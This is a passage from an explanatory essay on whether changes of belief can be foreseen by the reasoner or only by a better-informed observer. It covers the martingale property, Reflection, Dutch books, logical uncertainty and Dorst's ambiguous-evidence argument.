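# Belief drift a reasoner could foresee and belief drift only an outside observer can detect

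## What does it mean for a change of belief to be predictable?

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Credences change as people read the news, run experiments or finish a calculation. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have long asked whether a rational person can foresee such changes in their own credences. A simple argument that they cannot is that someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today. Yet people often foresee other people's changes of mind. For example, a chess master who watches a novice admire a losing move can probably predict that the novice will think less of it two turns later. The question also has some practical interest for language models, AI systems that often write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, because an outsider can compare a model's credence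 at the start of such a passage with its credence at the end.

Whether a change of belief counts as predictable depends on who is predicting it, what they have to work with, and whether they are predicting its direction or its average size.

### The balance of expected change

Take a reasoner who is waiting for evidence. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. The rules of probability require that

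P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

where P(H|E) is the credence in H that the reasoner will hold after learning E. On the left is the present credence. On the right is the average of the two possible future credences, each weighted by its chance of coming about. It follows that the possible rise, multiplied by its chance, exactly cancels the possible fall, multiplied by its chance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*; statisticians know the general result as the law of iterated expectations. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described their accusers' reasoning. The accusers took an evil life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, because witches supposedly take care to seem virtuous. They also counted both fear and calm in prison as proof. An accuser who would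 become more certain whatever the evidence showed has broken the rule, because they should already have held the higher credence before looking.

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) works through a case with more than two outcomes. An analyst wants to know the success rate of a process, starts with a dome-shaped distribution of belief centred on one half (a beta(2,2) distribution), and is considering two trials. Given that starting belief, the chances of zero, one and two successes are 3/10, 4/10 and 3/10, and the analyst's best estimate of the rate would then become 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. Weighting each estimate by its chance gives 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5, the original estimate. The full updated distributions, weighted the same way, also average to the original distribution. The statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, in *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition*, puts it this way: "today's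 prior is our expectation for tomorrow's posterior", where the prior is the credence before the evidence and the posterior is the credence after it.

Stated for any number of outcomes, this is the martingale property:

E[next credence | information] = present credence

Here E[ ] is the expected value (the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability) and the vertical bar means "given". Mathematicians use "martingale" for a fair game, in which a gambler's expected fortune after the next round equals their current fortune. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the same equality as a norm for rational belief, which he called Reflection.

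Drift is a failure of this balance. It is a non-zero average change in credence, as opposed to movement that averages out to zero.

### A likely direction is not a drift

People can sometimes predict which way their own beliefs will change, as Abram Demski points out in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Suppose someone is nearly sure of a universal law. Each new observation could be a counterexample, which would destroy the belief, but it will most likely fit the law and raise their credence slightly. So this person can be as confident that their credence will rise as they are in the law itself. The expected change is still zero, because the improbable large fall offsets the probable small rise.

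Waiting for a bus shows the same pattern in reverse. Suppose a passenger is 90% confident of arriving on time, and there is a 10% chance that the bus will appear within the next minute. If it does, confidence rises to 99%. If it doesn't, the empty road is weak evidence that something has gone wrong, and confidence falls to 89%. The passenger knows there is a 90% chance of being slightly less confident a minute from now. But the expected confidence is 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 99% = 90%, the same as now, so there is no drift even though a small drop is likely.

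Anyone looking for drift in a record of beliefs has to add up how far each credence rose or fell, because the number of rises and falls alone can't show whether there was drift.

### Uncertainty that thinking alone can remove

A reasoner's beliefs can change because of new evidence from outside or because the reasoner thinks for longer. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difference with a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. If the output depends on a coin toss that nobody has seen, more thought won't help. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, there is nothing left to observe, and the reasoner is uncertain only because they haven't done the calculation. More computation could remove this second kind of uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls logical uncertainty and defines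 as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a digit of π. If a claim about the digit is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and the rules forbid a lower credence in a consequence than in the statement it follows from. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that a perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real people lack that certainty, but they still manage to hold sensible credences about mathematics.

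Prime numbers make a good test case. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives 1/ln N as a reasonable guess for the probability that a large number N is prime, before any divisibility test, where ln is the natural logarithm. The guess rests on the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers; PrimePages' *prime number theorem* gives the same figure for a number picked at random. Suppose a person with a pencil is given an odd 40-digit number. The natural logarithm of 10^40 is about 92, so the guess for an arbitrary number of that size is a little over 1%. Half of all numbers are even, and no even number that large is prime, so the chance for an odd one is twice as high, 2/92 or about 2.2%.

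The person could not get much further with a pencil. Checking a number near 10^40 by plain division means trying every prime up to its square root, 10^20. There are about two billion billion of these, so at one division a second the check would take about seventy billion years. Faster methods exist for numbers of special forms. In 1876 the mathematician Édouard Lucas proved a 39-digit number prime, and PrimePages' *The Largest Known prime by Year* suggests that it may forever remain the largest prime found by hand. The next record, set in 1951 with a mechanical desk calculator, had 44 digits. MathWorld reports that modern software takes a hundredth of a second to identify that 44-digit number as prime and four hundredths to produce a full proof.

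Suppose an onlooker has typed the person's 40-digit number into a laptop, seen that it is prime, and is about to show the person the screen. The onlooker can foresee that the person's credence that the number is prime will rise from 2.2% to 100%, a change of nearly 98 points. The person assigns a 2.2% chance to a rise to 100% and a 97.8% chance to a fall to 0%, so the change the person expects, averaged over both outcomes, is zero.

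The balance holds for small steps of thought too. Before the laptop comes out, the person might add up the digits to see whether 3 divides the number. A third of odd numbers fail this test, in which case the credence drops to zero. The other two thirds pass, and the credence goes up by half, from 2.2% to 3.3%. Two thirds of 3.3% is 2.2%, so the credence will again probably rise, but its expected change is zero. The onlooker, who has seen the screen, knows that this number will pass this test and every later one that the person does correctly.

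The two of them have the same digits in front of them, and those digits determine the answer, so in the usual sense they have the same information about the number. If "information" in the martingale formula meant everything that follows from what a person has been told, the expected next credence would be 1 from the outset, and the person's 2.2% would already violate the formula. For a reasoner who needs time to calculate, the formula makes sense only relative to a stated body of information and a stated amount of computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues found one way to make this exact, by asking whether a bettor with limited computing time could profit from the reasoner's credences.

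Whether a change of belief is predictable depends on what the observer knows, even when nobody is short of computing power. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* considers two rival hypotheses, each with a starting credence of 0.50. If the first is true, the data will on average raise its credence to 0.60, and if it is false, they will on average lower it to 0.40. Evidence moves people towards the truth on average, so someone who already knows which hypothesis is true can foresee a ten-point move in a known direction. The reasoner does not know, so has to average 0.60 and 0.40, and expects to stay at 0.50.

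### A thousand numbers

One number is not enough to tell whether the person's 2.2% was a good credence. If the person gives that credence to each of 1,000 random odd 40-digit numbers and the laptop then checks them, about 22 will turn out to be prime. The credence rises by 97.8 points for each of those and falls by 2.2 points for each of the other 978. The rises and the falls each total about 2,150 points, so the average change is zero. (Luck will shift the count of primes by five or so in a typical batch, which moves the average by about half a point.) An onlooker who ran the laptop beforehand could have predicted all 1,000 changes, even though the credences were right on average and did not drift across the batch.

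A second person, who has no particular method, does worse by giving every number a starting probability of 10%. That probability then rises by 90 points for the same 22 numbers and falls by 10 for the other 978, an average fall of about 8 points, which is far too large to put down to luck. The 10% figure also breaks two of the standards that Garrabrant and colleagues collect for good reasoning about logical facts. One is that credences should match the rate at which similar claims are true. The other is that about a proportion p of the claims given a probability p should turn out to be true. Here the person gives each claim a probability of 10%, but only about 2% of the claims are true.

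The second person cannot find the problem by checking the martingale formula against their own credences. They think that one number in ten is prime, so they expect their credence to rise by 90 points for a tenth of the numbers and fall by 10 for the rest, which gives an expected change of zero. To find the 8 points, they need more information, such as the prime number theorem, if they know it and think to apply it, or a record of their own past results. Ten results would be too few, since ten numbers in a row with no prime among them is unremarkable even if the 10% is right. A hundred would be enough, because the record would probably show two or three primes where the person expected ten, and if 10% were the true rate, two or fewer would come up only about once in 500 tries.

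### What an observer may have that the reasoner lacks

An observer with a laptop has more computing power than a reasoner with a pencil. Observers can have other advantages too, and distinguishing them matters because the reasoner could acquire some more easily than others.

- Facts about the world. A friend who has just seen the bus broken down two streets away can foresee the passenger's disappointment.
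- Computing power. The onlooker's laptop is the plain case: no new facts about the number, only a faster way of drawing out what the digits imply.
- Records of many past runs. Someone who has kept the second person's last thousand answers can predict an average fall of 8 points over the next thousand without testing a single number.
- A view of the reasoner's internals. Someone reading the worksheet over the person's shoulder may spot a slip in line three and know what wrong conclusion will come out at line forty.
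- Control over what the reasoner sees next. An observer who quietly hands over nothing but primes can count on a rise of 98 points every time, although the person's 2.2% would have been right for numbers picked at random.

A reasoner who knows that evidence has been selected can correct for the selection. Demski discusses a listener who faces a clever arguer, someone paid to defend a conclusion who presents only the evidence that helps it. He advises the listener to estimate how convincing the case would look given that much cherry-picking, and then to respond to the difference between that and the case actually made. The listener should raise their credence if the case is better than expected and lower it if the case is worse, so that the expected change is zero. To do this, the listener has to know that someone is selecting the evidence and roughly how hard they have looked.

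Drift is foreseeable by the reasoner if the reasoner could predict it before it occurs, using its own information and computing power. Drift is detectable only from outside if an observer can predict it, but only with information, records, access or computing power that the reasoner lacks. The second kind occurs when the person with the pencil is faced with the one number that the onlooker has already tested. Given the laptop's result, the expected change in the person's belief is nearly 98 points, but the person has no means of predicting it.

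The second person's drift can be of either kind. If they have a full notebook in a drawer, they could foresee the 8-point fall even if they never open the drawer, because the definition depends on what they could have predicted, not what they did predict. If the same person gives the same 10% to the same numbers on the first day, with no notebook and no theorem, only someone else could detect the drift.

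## Is it always irrational to foresee a change in your own belief?

Someone who could open a drawer and learn that their credences will soon fall by 8 points on average seems to have a good reason to lower them today. In 1984 van Fraassen turned this thought into the principle he called Reflection. The statistician Michael Goldstein had defended a closely related rule the year before. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states the principle in this form:

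P(A | tomorrow's credence in A is r) = r

Here P is the person's credence today. Supposing they will be 70% confident of A tomorrow, they should be 70% confident of it now, much as they would adopt a trusted expert's opinion. Averaging over every credence they might have tomorrow gives the martingale property, so a person who satisfies Reflection never foresees drift in their own beliefs.

### The betting argument

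Van Fraassen defends the principle with an argument about betting. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.60 that it will rain on Sunday and is certain that tomorrow their credence will be 0.70. Today they think $0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains on Sunday, so they sell one to a bookmaker for that much. Tomorrow they will think $0.70 is fair, so they will buy it back at that price. They lose ten cents whether or not it rains.

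A set of bets like this, each acceptable by the agent's credences but together guaranteeing a loss, is a Dutch book. A plan for offering such bets at different times is a Dutch strategy. The bookmaker here needs no knowledge of the weather, only what the person already knows about their own credences. (A bookmaker who knew more than the agent could take money from almost anyone, so the argument has to exclude that.)

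The two trades guarantee a loss only because the person is certain that their credence will be 0.70 tomorrow. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.50, so that 0.70 is only the expected value. Selling today and buying back tomorrow then loses 30 cents if the credence rises and gains 10 cents if it falls. The average loss is still 10 cents, but the person might come out ahead.

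To make the loss certain again, the bookmaker has to find a possible future credence that the person does not trust today. There must be one, because otherwise their present credence would be 0.70. Say that they trust the 0.50, but that on the supposition of being at 0.90 tomorrow they would be only 0.70 confident of rain now. (Half of 0.70 plus half of 0.50 gives the present 0.60.) Van Fraassen's recipe, as Briggs sets it out, then calls for three bets, which bring the bookmaker these gains:

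| Bet | Credence rises to 0.90, rain | Credence rises to 0.90, dry | Credence falls to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today: buy a $1 rain ticket for $0.70, with a full refund unless the credence rises | +$0.30 | −$0.70 | $0 |
| Today: bet $0.10 at even odds that the credence will fall | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | +$0.10 |
| Tomorrow, only after a rise: sell a $1 rain ticket for $0.90 | −$0.10 | +$0.90 | no bet |
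| Total | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

The person finds each bet fair at the time they accept it. In general, the bookmaker gains d(r − n), where r is the distrusted future credence, n is the person's credence today supposing they will end up at r, and d is the chance of ending up at r. Here that is 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.70), or ten cents.

### How likely can a large rise be?

Reflection also limits the probability a person can assign to their credence growing many times over. Let c be their present credence, which we assume is positive, and let p be the probability they assign to their later credence being at least x times as large. Their expected later credence is at least p × xc, because the remaining cases cannot contribute less than zero. Under Reflection the expected later credence is c, so p × xc ≤ c, and therefore p ≤ 1/x.

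Someone with 5% credence in a claim can give at most a 1 in 10 chance to that credence reaching 50%, and someone at 1% can give at most a 1 in 50 chance. This limit holds however long they wait, because the same calculation applies if they count their credence when it first reaches 50%, or at the end if it never does.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes growing more worried about AI when he saw recent language models at work, even though he had long expected AI systems to improve a great deal. He thought he could have foreseen this change. He advises people to ask how worried they will feel once they can see advanced AI up close, and to let that inform how worried they are now.

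The bound lets us check such a case with numbers. Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%, thinks it 80% likely that they will live to see very capable AI, and expects to raise their estimate to 50% if they do. They give a tenfold rise an 80% chance, but the bound allows at most 10%. The 5% may be too low, or one of the other two figures may be too high. They could also keep all three if they think their future self will overreact.

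### When the later belief is the worse one

Philosophers have collected many cases in which a person foresees a change in their credence and seems right not to make the change early. Briggs sorts these cases into six types.

David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain they will take it tonight can foresee their confidence rising by nearly 99 points. By Reflection, they should be 99% confident already, which would be absurd. William Talbott's example involves only ordinary forgetting. A person eating spaghetti knows that they will one day forget this dinner and remember only that they eat spaghetti one evening in ten. Their credence that they ate spaghetti tonight will then fall from nearly 100% to 10%, but that gives them no reason to doubt now that they are eating it.

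Frank Arntzenius showed that a person can foresee such a fall even if they will lose no memories. In his example, monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks will replace the traveller's memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. A traveller who goes by the mountains will remember the trip correctly, but will know on arrival that they would have the same memories either way. While still on the mountain path, they can therefore foresee that their confidence in having taken it will fall from 100% to 50%.

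In Patrick Maher's example, a magician called Persi is about to report how a coin landed. A listener is 90% sure that Persi knows the outcome and thinks he will otherwise guess, so the listener gives the report a 95% chance of being right. But Persi is so eloquent that the listener will believe him completely. This violates Reflection, because the listener is now only 95% confident of heads on the supposition that they will later be certain of it. The listener's credence in heads does not drift, because it is equally likely to end up at 100% or 0%, which average to the present 50%. However, their credence that Persi knows the outcome will drift from 90% to 100% whatever he reports.

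An average drift of zero does not show that someone will respond well to their evidence, because they may overreact in both directions and the errors will cancel.

### Two people who disagree

Christensen concluded that the betting argument for Reflection fails. Suppose one person's credence in rain is 0.60 and another's is 0.70. A bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains from the first for $0.60 and sell it to the second for $0.70, so the two together are certain to lose ten cents. Nobody would infer that either of them is irrational, since they merely disagree. Christensen argues, in Briggs's summary, that the same is true of one person's beliefs on two different days. Someone who believes something on Monday and its opposite on Tuesday has changed their mind without contradicting themselves.

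Briggs thinks this goes too far. People draw conclusions over time and make plans they will have to carry out later, so their earlier and later beliefs need to fit together better than those of two strangers. They should be free to change their minds, but not to adopt a policy for changing them that makes no sense by their current standards.

Christensen's comparison does support a more limited conclusion, that the ten-cent loss can't by itself show who is at fault, or whether anyone is. Unlike the two strangers, a person who foresees their own drift is aware of both credences at once and can revise one of them. Whether they should revise it depends on why they expect the change.

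### Trusting your future self

Briggs's own version, Qualified Reflection, applies only to people who are certain that they will conditionalize and that whatever they come to treat as evidence will be true. People conditionalize if, on learning E, they adopt their old P(A|E) as their new credence in A. With a few idealising assumptions, Reflection then follows from the rules of probability, without an argument about bets. The principle does not apply to the diner who will forget the spaghetti or to Persi's listener, because neither expects to conditionalize.

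It does apply to Luc Bovens's proposed counterexample, a scientist with strong evidence for a ground-breaking hypothesis. The scientist knows that most scientists at small universities come to doubt such discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Bovens argued that expecting contrary evidence is not the same as having it. Briggs replies that if the scientist expects true evidence that isn't misleading, and expects to respond to it properly, they should already doubt the hypothesis.

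Hardly anyone is certain that they will always conditionalize. For everyone else, Briggs offers Distorted Reflection:

P(A | tomorrow's credence in A is r) = r − D

D is how far the person, judging by their present credences, expects r to exceed what the evidence will support. It is 0.05 for Persi's listener and nearly 0.99 for the person who expects to take LSQ. In the LSQ case, D cancels the drug's whole effect, so the person's present credence stays the same.

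Averaging both sides over every possible r turns the left side into the present credence and r into the expected later credence, so the drift a person foresees equals the average value of D. For anyone whose credences obey the rules of probability, then, foreseeing drift means expecting one's later credences to err in a particular direction.

### Is self-doubt incoherent?

The betting argument makes no exception for drugs or forgotten dinners, so Briggs has to explain why a guaranteed loss doesn't show that these people are irrational. Briggs proposes a suppositional test, which checks how the bets a person actually makes would turn out in other possible worlds. If the bets lose in every world, the person is incoherent, but if they win in some, the person may only be self-doubting, meaning that they suspect themselves of incoherence.

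Suppose the credence of the person betting on rain falls to 0.50. They have made only the first two bets in the table and have lost ten cents. Those bets would have won them 80 cents in a world where their credence had risen and Sunday had stayed dry, so by this test they are self-doubting. If people who actually break conditionalization can't be mistaken about what they have learned, their bets lose in every world the test considers, because they learned the same thing in all of those worlds.

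Mahtani objects, in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, that Briggs's test counts too many people as incoherent. Suppose the person betting on rain will know tomorrow what their own credence is. That knowledge would be part of their evidence, so the test would consider only worlds in which their credence had fallen, and the two bets lose in all of those. The same would happen to a diner who suspects today that they will forget eating spaghetti. If someone later offers them a bet on what they ate, their answer will reveal their credence to them, and the test will then count them as incoherent. It is hard to see how learning one's own credence could make someone incoherent.

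Briggs replied in correspondence that such people are incoherent, because a coherent person must know for certain that they will conditionalize. Mahtani answers with the example of a spectator at a chess match. A reliable chess master says that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator knows the rules, works quickly through the moves and correctly identifies which player it is, but isn't quite certain that the reasoning was right. Calling this spectator incoherent would be unreasonable. Mahtani concludes that the betting arguments for Reflection and for conditionalization must either both succeed or both fail.

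In a later paper, *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani proposes a different test, which requires the bets to lose under any interpretation of the claims they are about. By this standard, the argument for the probability axioms succeeds, the argument for Reflection fails, and the case of conditionalization remains open. Rescorla comes closer to Briggs's original verdict, arguing in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that the argument for Reflection depends on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without those assumptions, a person who violates Reflection but conditionalizes faces no sure loss, while a person who follows any other updating rule still does.

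Mahtani's objection seems to defeat Briggs's test, but not the distinction the test was meant to draw. A person may suspect they will handle evidence badly without ever doing so, and a guaranteed loss is poor evidence that the suspicion itself is irrational.

### Evidence that is hard to read

The drugged and forgetful people expect to get worse at judging the question. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) defends a more surprising kind of foreseen drift, in which the person expects to become more accurate.

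In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters with gaps, such as P_A_ET (PLANET), can be completed to form an English word. A fair coin has determined whether her puzzle has a solution, so her credence that it does starts at 50%. If there is a word, she has a 50% chance of finding it. On the standard account, her credence rises to 100% if she finds a word and falls to 1/3 if she doesn't. She finds a word a quarter of the time, so her expected credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, and there is no drift.

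Dorst thinks this leaves something out. When Haley finds nothing, she may wonder whether she has missed an obvious answer, and the letters may look more or less like a word. He calls such evidence ambiguous, because she can't be sure how confident it ought to make her. In his simple model, her rational credence after an unsuccessful search is 2/3 if there was a word and 1/3 if there wasn't. The expected rational credence is then

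1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 7/12

or about 58%. The drift of 8 points is a real one, foreseeable on average, and Haley herself can calculate it in advance. It arises because solvable puzzles tend to move her credence further towards the truth than unsolvable ones do. Her credence is never less accurate than on the standard account, and it is more accurate whenever she misses a word.

Dorst also ran an experiment in which some participants saw a solvable puzzle if a coin landed heads, and others saw one if it landed tails. After the puzzles, the average credence in heads was 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. Two other groups saw marbles drawn from urns, evidence that was sometimes weak but easy to interpret, and their credences diverged much less. The result shows that Dorst could predict the drift but, as he acknowledges, not that the participants could have. It also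 cannot settle whether their credences were rational.

The LessWrong post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* denies that there is any ambiguity. It argues that Haley already has a credence in each combination of whether there is a word and whether she finds one. Those four credences determine what she should think after an unsuccessful search, so Reflection can't fail. Dorst replies that this assumes she can always tell exactly what evidence she has. In his model, she responds to how word-like the letters are without being sure whether they are word-like.

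In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow uses the same connection between ambiguity and drift to argue for the opposite conclusion. He considers a person who wants to believe that they are popular and looks for a way to investigate the question that they can expect to produce mostly favourable evidence. He argues that no such investigation is possible, and that this supports the view that people can tell what their evidence is. Dorst and Salow agree that rational drift would require evidence that people can't fully identify, but they disagree about whether it is more plausible that such evidence exists or that nobody can rationally investigate in this way.

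Haley's drift also depends on her being unsure which credence is rational. In Dorst's model, a credence of 2/3 is rational only when there is a word, and 1/3 only when there is none, so if she could tell which was rational, she would know whether there is a word. She may well know her own credence, as long as she can doubt that it is the rational one. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) examine a related case in which an agent does not know her own credences. The agent will become certain of heads if a coin lands heads but will stay at 50% if it lands tails, so her expected credence in heads is 75%, a drift of 25 points.

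A bookmaker can exploit her by buying from her today, for $0.50, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she still prices such tickets at $0.50 tomorrow, the bookmaker sells her two, and if she prices them at $1, the bookmaker does nothing. She loses $0.50 either way. To avoid the loss, she has to notice that she is about to name a price of $0.50, infer that the coin landed tails and drop her credence in heads to zero, which also ends the drift. If the bookmaker must fix every offer in advance, without reacting to her prices, she faces no sure loss. Zollman and Dorst conclude that this drift can last only if her actions are an unreliable guide to her credences. People's actions may be unreliable in this way. For instance, someone who judges a bet by imagining a handful of possible outcomes might accept an even bet on something they think only 40% likely.

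Large drifts are harder to defend. Dorst shows that if a person expects their later credences to be a better guide to every decision, and is 90% sure of ending up at least 90% confident of something, they must already be at least 81% confident of it. This is the 1/x bound again, and it holds even when the evidence is ambiguous. Yet Dorst wants to explain how people can predict that they will become political partisans. He imagines Haley, who starts out about 50% confident that more than half of the coins landed heads. She can foresee that a long series of puzzles will leave her nearly certain of it.

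To get this result, Dorst lets Haley forget each string of letters and requires only that each step improve her expected accuracy on the questions she cares about. Every step meets that standard when she takes it, but before she starts, she expects the whole series to make her less accurate. This is a much weaker defence than the one he gives for a single puzzle, since Haley knows from the start that her final near-certainty will be wrong about half the time.

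### Credences held partway through

People also hold credences while they are still working something out. The philosopher Julia Staffel calls these transitional attitudes, and distinguishes them from the terminal attitudes people hold once they finish deliberating. A foreseeable change in a transitional attitude may not be irrational, because the person never meant the attitude as a final answer.

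Suppose a juror reads a case file in which all the prosecution's documents come first. Halfway through, those documents alone would support a 90% credence in the defendant's guilt, but the juror knows the defence has yet to reply and expects to finish at 60% on average. If 90% is the juror's actual credence, they can foresee a drift of 30 points, and they would pay $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if the defendant is guilty, while expecting to value it at $0.60 by the end of the file. If the 90% only measures the strength of the prosecution's case, the juror's credence in guilt should already be about 60%, and they foresee no drift. A juror who would bet or vote on the 90% if interrupted therefore can't excuse the drift by calling the credence provisional.

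Many provisional credences involve no foreseeable drift. The person with the pencil who tests whether 3 divides a number expects to revise their 2.2% credence, but the possible rise and the possible fall cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

### When thinking costs more than it's worth

Thinking takes time, and sometimes a quick answer is good enough. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, among others, study resource rationality, which judges people by how well they use their limited time and computing power. So a person might know that more thought would improve a credence and reasonably decide not to think further.

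Usually this involves no foreseeable drift, because a person can be unsure of the answer without knowing that their guess is too high. The person with the notebook in the drawer is a harder case. They give a 10% credence to each odd 40-digit number being prime, when the true rate is about 2.2%. If they pay $0.10 for each ticket that returns $1 if a number is prime, they lose 7.8 cents per ticket on average. If reading the notebook would take an hour that they value at $20, it would pay for itself after about 260 tickets. For a single ticket, they would be right not to read it, even though they could have foreseen the drift.

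Once they have read the notebook, this excuse no longer applies, because writing down 2% takes no longer than writing down 10%. The effort of thinking can justify not finding out about a drift, but rarely keeping one that the person already knows about, since correcting an average error takes only a subtraction.

Some people can't make the correction, and Reflection may be the wrong goal for them. Zollman and Dorst point out that their agent could satisfy Reflection by ignoring the coin and staying at 50% even when it lands heads. She would have no drift, but she would be worse informed, and her decisions would be no better than before and possibly worse. They suggest that it may be rational to keep the drift if she has no better way to remove it.

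### When is foreseeing the change enough?

Foreseeing drift is enough to call a person irrational when they expect their later credence to be a sound response to true evidence, know roughly what it will be on average, and could easily adopt that average now. Their present credence is then at fault. If they expect a drug, a failing memory or a persuasive friend to cause the change, they should keep their present credence and, if they can, avoid the cause. Ambiguous evidence remains a disputed exception, and the best argument for it covers only modest drifts in people who can't be sure how confident their evidence should make them.

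By this standard, the person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and expects to put it at 50% later has to decide whether to trust their future self's judgment. They should already be more worried if they expect to learn something about how dangerous the systems are, but they can stay at 5% if they expect to become alarmed only because the people around them are.

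## If only a better-informed observer can foresee the drift, is the reasoner at fault?

The onlooker with the laptop can foresee that the person with the pencil, who is at first 2.2% confident that their number is prime, will become certain of it. The person can't foresee this and has made no mistake, yet the onlooker could repeatedly win money by betting against them. Whether this counts against the person depends on whether the onlooker is a fair bookmaker, and views differ on what a fair bookmaker may know.

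### What the bookmaker may know

Anyone can lose to a bookmaker who has seen the result. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani gives the example of Betty, who knows that someone has tossed a fair coin but can't see how it landed. She pays £0.50 for a ticket that returns £1 if the coin landed heads. A bookmaker who had peeked could choose to offer her this ticket only when the coin landed tails. Betty would then lose every time, even though nothing is wrong with her credences.

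To exclude such cases, Mahtani holds the agent's credences fixed and lets everything else vary. She imagines a bookmaker who can see only a spreadsheet of the agent's credences. Alan is 60% confident that all whales are mammals and 50% confident that not all of them are. He would pay £0.60 for a ticket that returns £1 if all whales are mammals and £0.50 for a ticket that returns £1 if not, so he loses £0.10 either way. Betty is safe from this bookmaker because her spreadsheet doesn't show how the coin landed.

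Bets placed at different times need a further rule. Suppose someone is 50% confident in the morning that the cricket will be cancelled, then sees storm clouds gather and is 75% confident by lunchtime. A bookmaker who knew this in advance could buy a ticket from them for £0.50 that pays £1 if the cricket is cancelled, then sell it back for £0.75. The person would lose £0.25 despite responding sensibly to the weather. Mahtani therefore lets the bookmaker refresh the spreadsheet during the day but not look ahead.

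Zollman and Dorst think it is still a mistake to limit the bookmaker to what the agent knows. Suppose an agent has tossed a coin and is looking at the heads side, but has left her credence in heads at 50%. It would be strange to make the bookmaker look away, since the agent is ignoring evidence she already has. Zollman and Dorst would give the bookmaker the same evidence as the agent, whether or not she has used it. They would not count losses from changes she couldn't have anticipated, such as a neurosurgeon tampering with her brain.

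### A bookmaker who can calculate

These rules work for coins and clouds but not for arithmetic. Suppose the onlooker offers the person with the pencil 2.2 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is prime. The person thinks this is fair, sells the ticket and loses 97.8 cents. They would lose however the rest of the world turned out, because the number is prime in every possible world. If it had been composite, the onlooker could have sold them the ticket instead, and their loss would have been just as certain. The person is therefore incoherent by the same test that clears Betty.

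Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with noting in 1990 that Bruno de Finetti's classic Dutch book argument is implausibly strong. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. An agent is safe from every such bookmaker only if they are logically omniscient, which means they know everything that follows from what they know.

The philosopher Ian Hacking had already looked for a weaker standard in 1967. He and others proposed letting an agent be less confident of a consequence than of the statement it follows from until the agent has proved the link. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't settle what the agent should believe in the meantime. Someone who hasn't tested the 40-digit number could follow the relaxed rule and be 2%, 10% or 90% confident that it is prime. Hacking and Eells also wanted to weaken the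 ban on Dutch books, because they hoped that reasoners who are hard to exploit in practice would reason well. Garrabrant and colleagues built their own theory on this idea.

Mahtani requires that the bets lose under any interpretation, which in effect hides the meanings of the agent's words from the bookmaker. The bookmaker may know any fact about the world, but not what "whale" and "mammal" mean. Alan loses whatever those words mean, but the person with the pencil might not, because "prime" might mean "even" for all the bookmaker can tell.

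This excuses ignorance of arithmetic but not of logic, because words like "and" and "not" keep their meanings under every interpretation. A long formula built from 40 simple claims may be true by logic alone, and anyone less than certain of it then faces a sure loss under every interpretation. Yet checking all of the roughly one trillion combinations of true and false for those claims would take 35,000 years at one a second.

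The ban on looking ahead has a similar problem. The cricket fan's later credence depends on clouds that haven't formed yet, whereas the person with the pencil will change their mind only because of digits already on the page. A bookmaker with the same digits and a faster machine can work out the person's future credence from present facts. To keep him from knowing it, the ban would have to restrict his calculations, and it doesn't specify how much calculation is too much. With unlimited computing power, he could run a copy of the agent, find out where its credences will go wrong, and bet accordingly.

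Any workable rule therefore has to limit the bookmaker's computing power as well as his information. Zollman and Dorst would give him the same limits as the agent. If she can't solve NP-hard problems, for which nobody has found a fast general method, he isn't allowed to either, because a loss is only "sure" if she could have known it was coming. Garrabrant and colleagues allow any betting strategy that a computer can produce in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They also ask whether the bookmaker's profits can grow without limit while his risk stays bounded, instead of whether he has a guaranteed profit.

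For a single credence, like the 2.2%, the bookmaker seems unnecessary. If we decide what he may know by asking what the agent could have known, we might as well ask that directly and leave out the bets. Bets are more useful for judging a long series of credences, because a ban on unlimited profits also covers mistakes that nobody has thought to list.

### Credences the agent can't see

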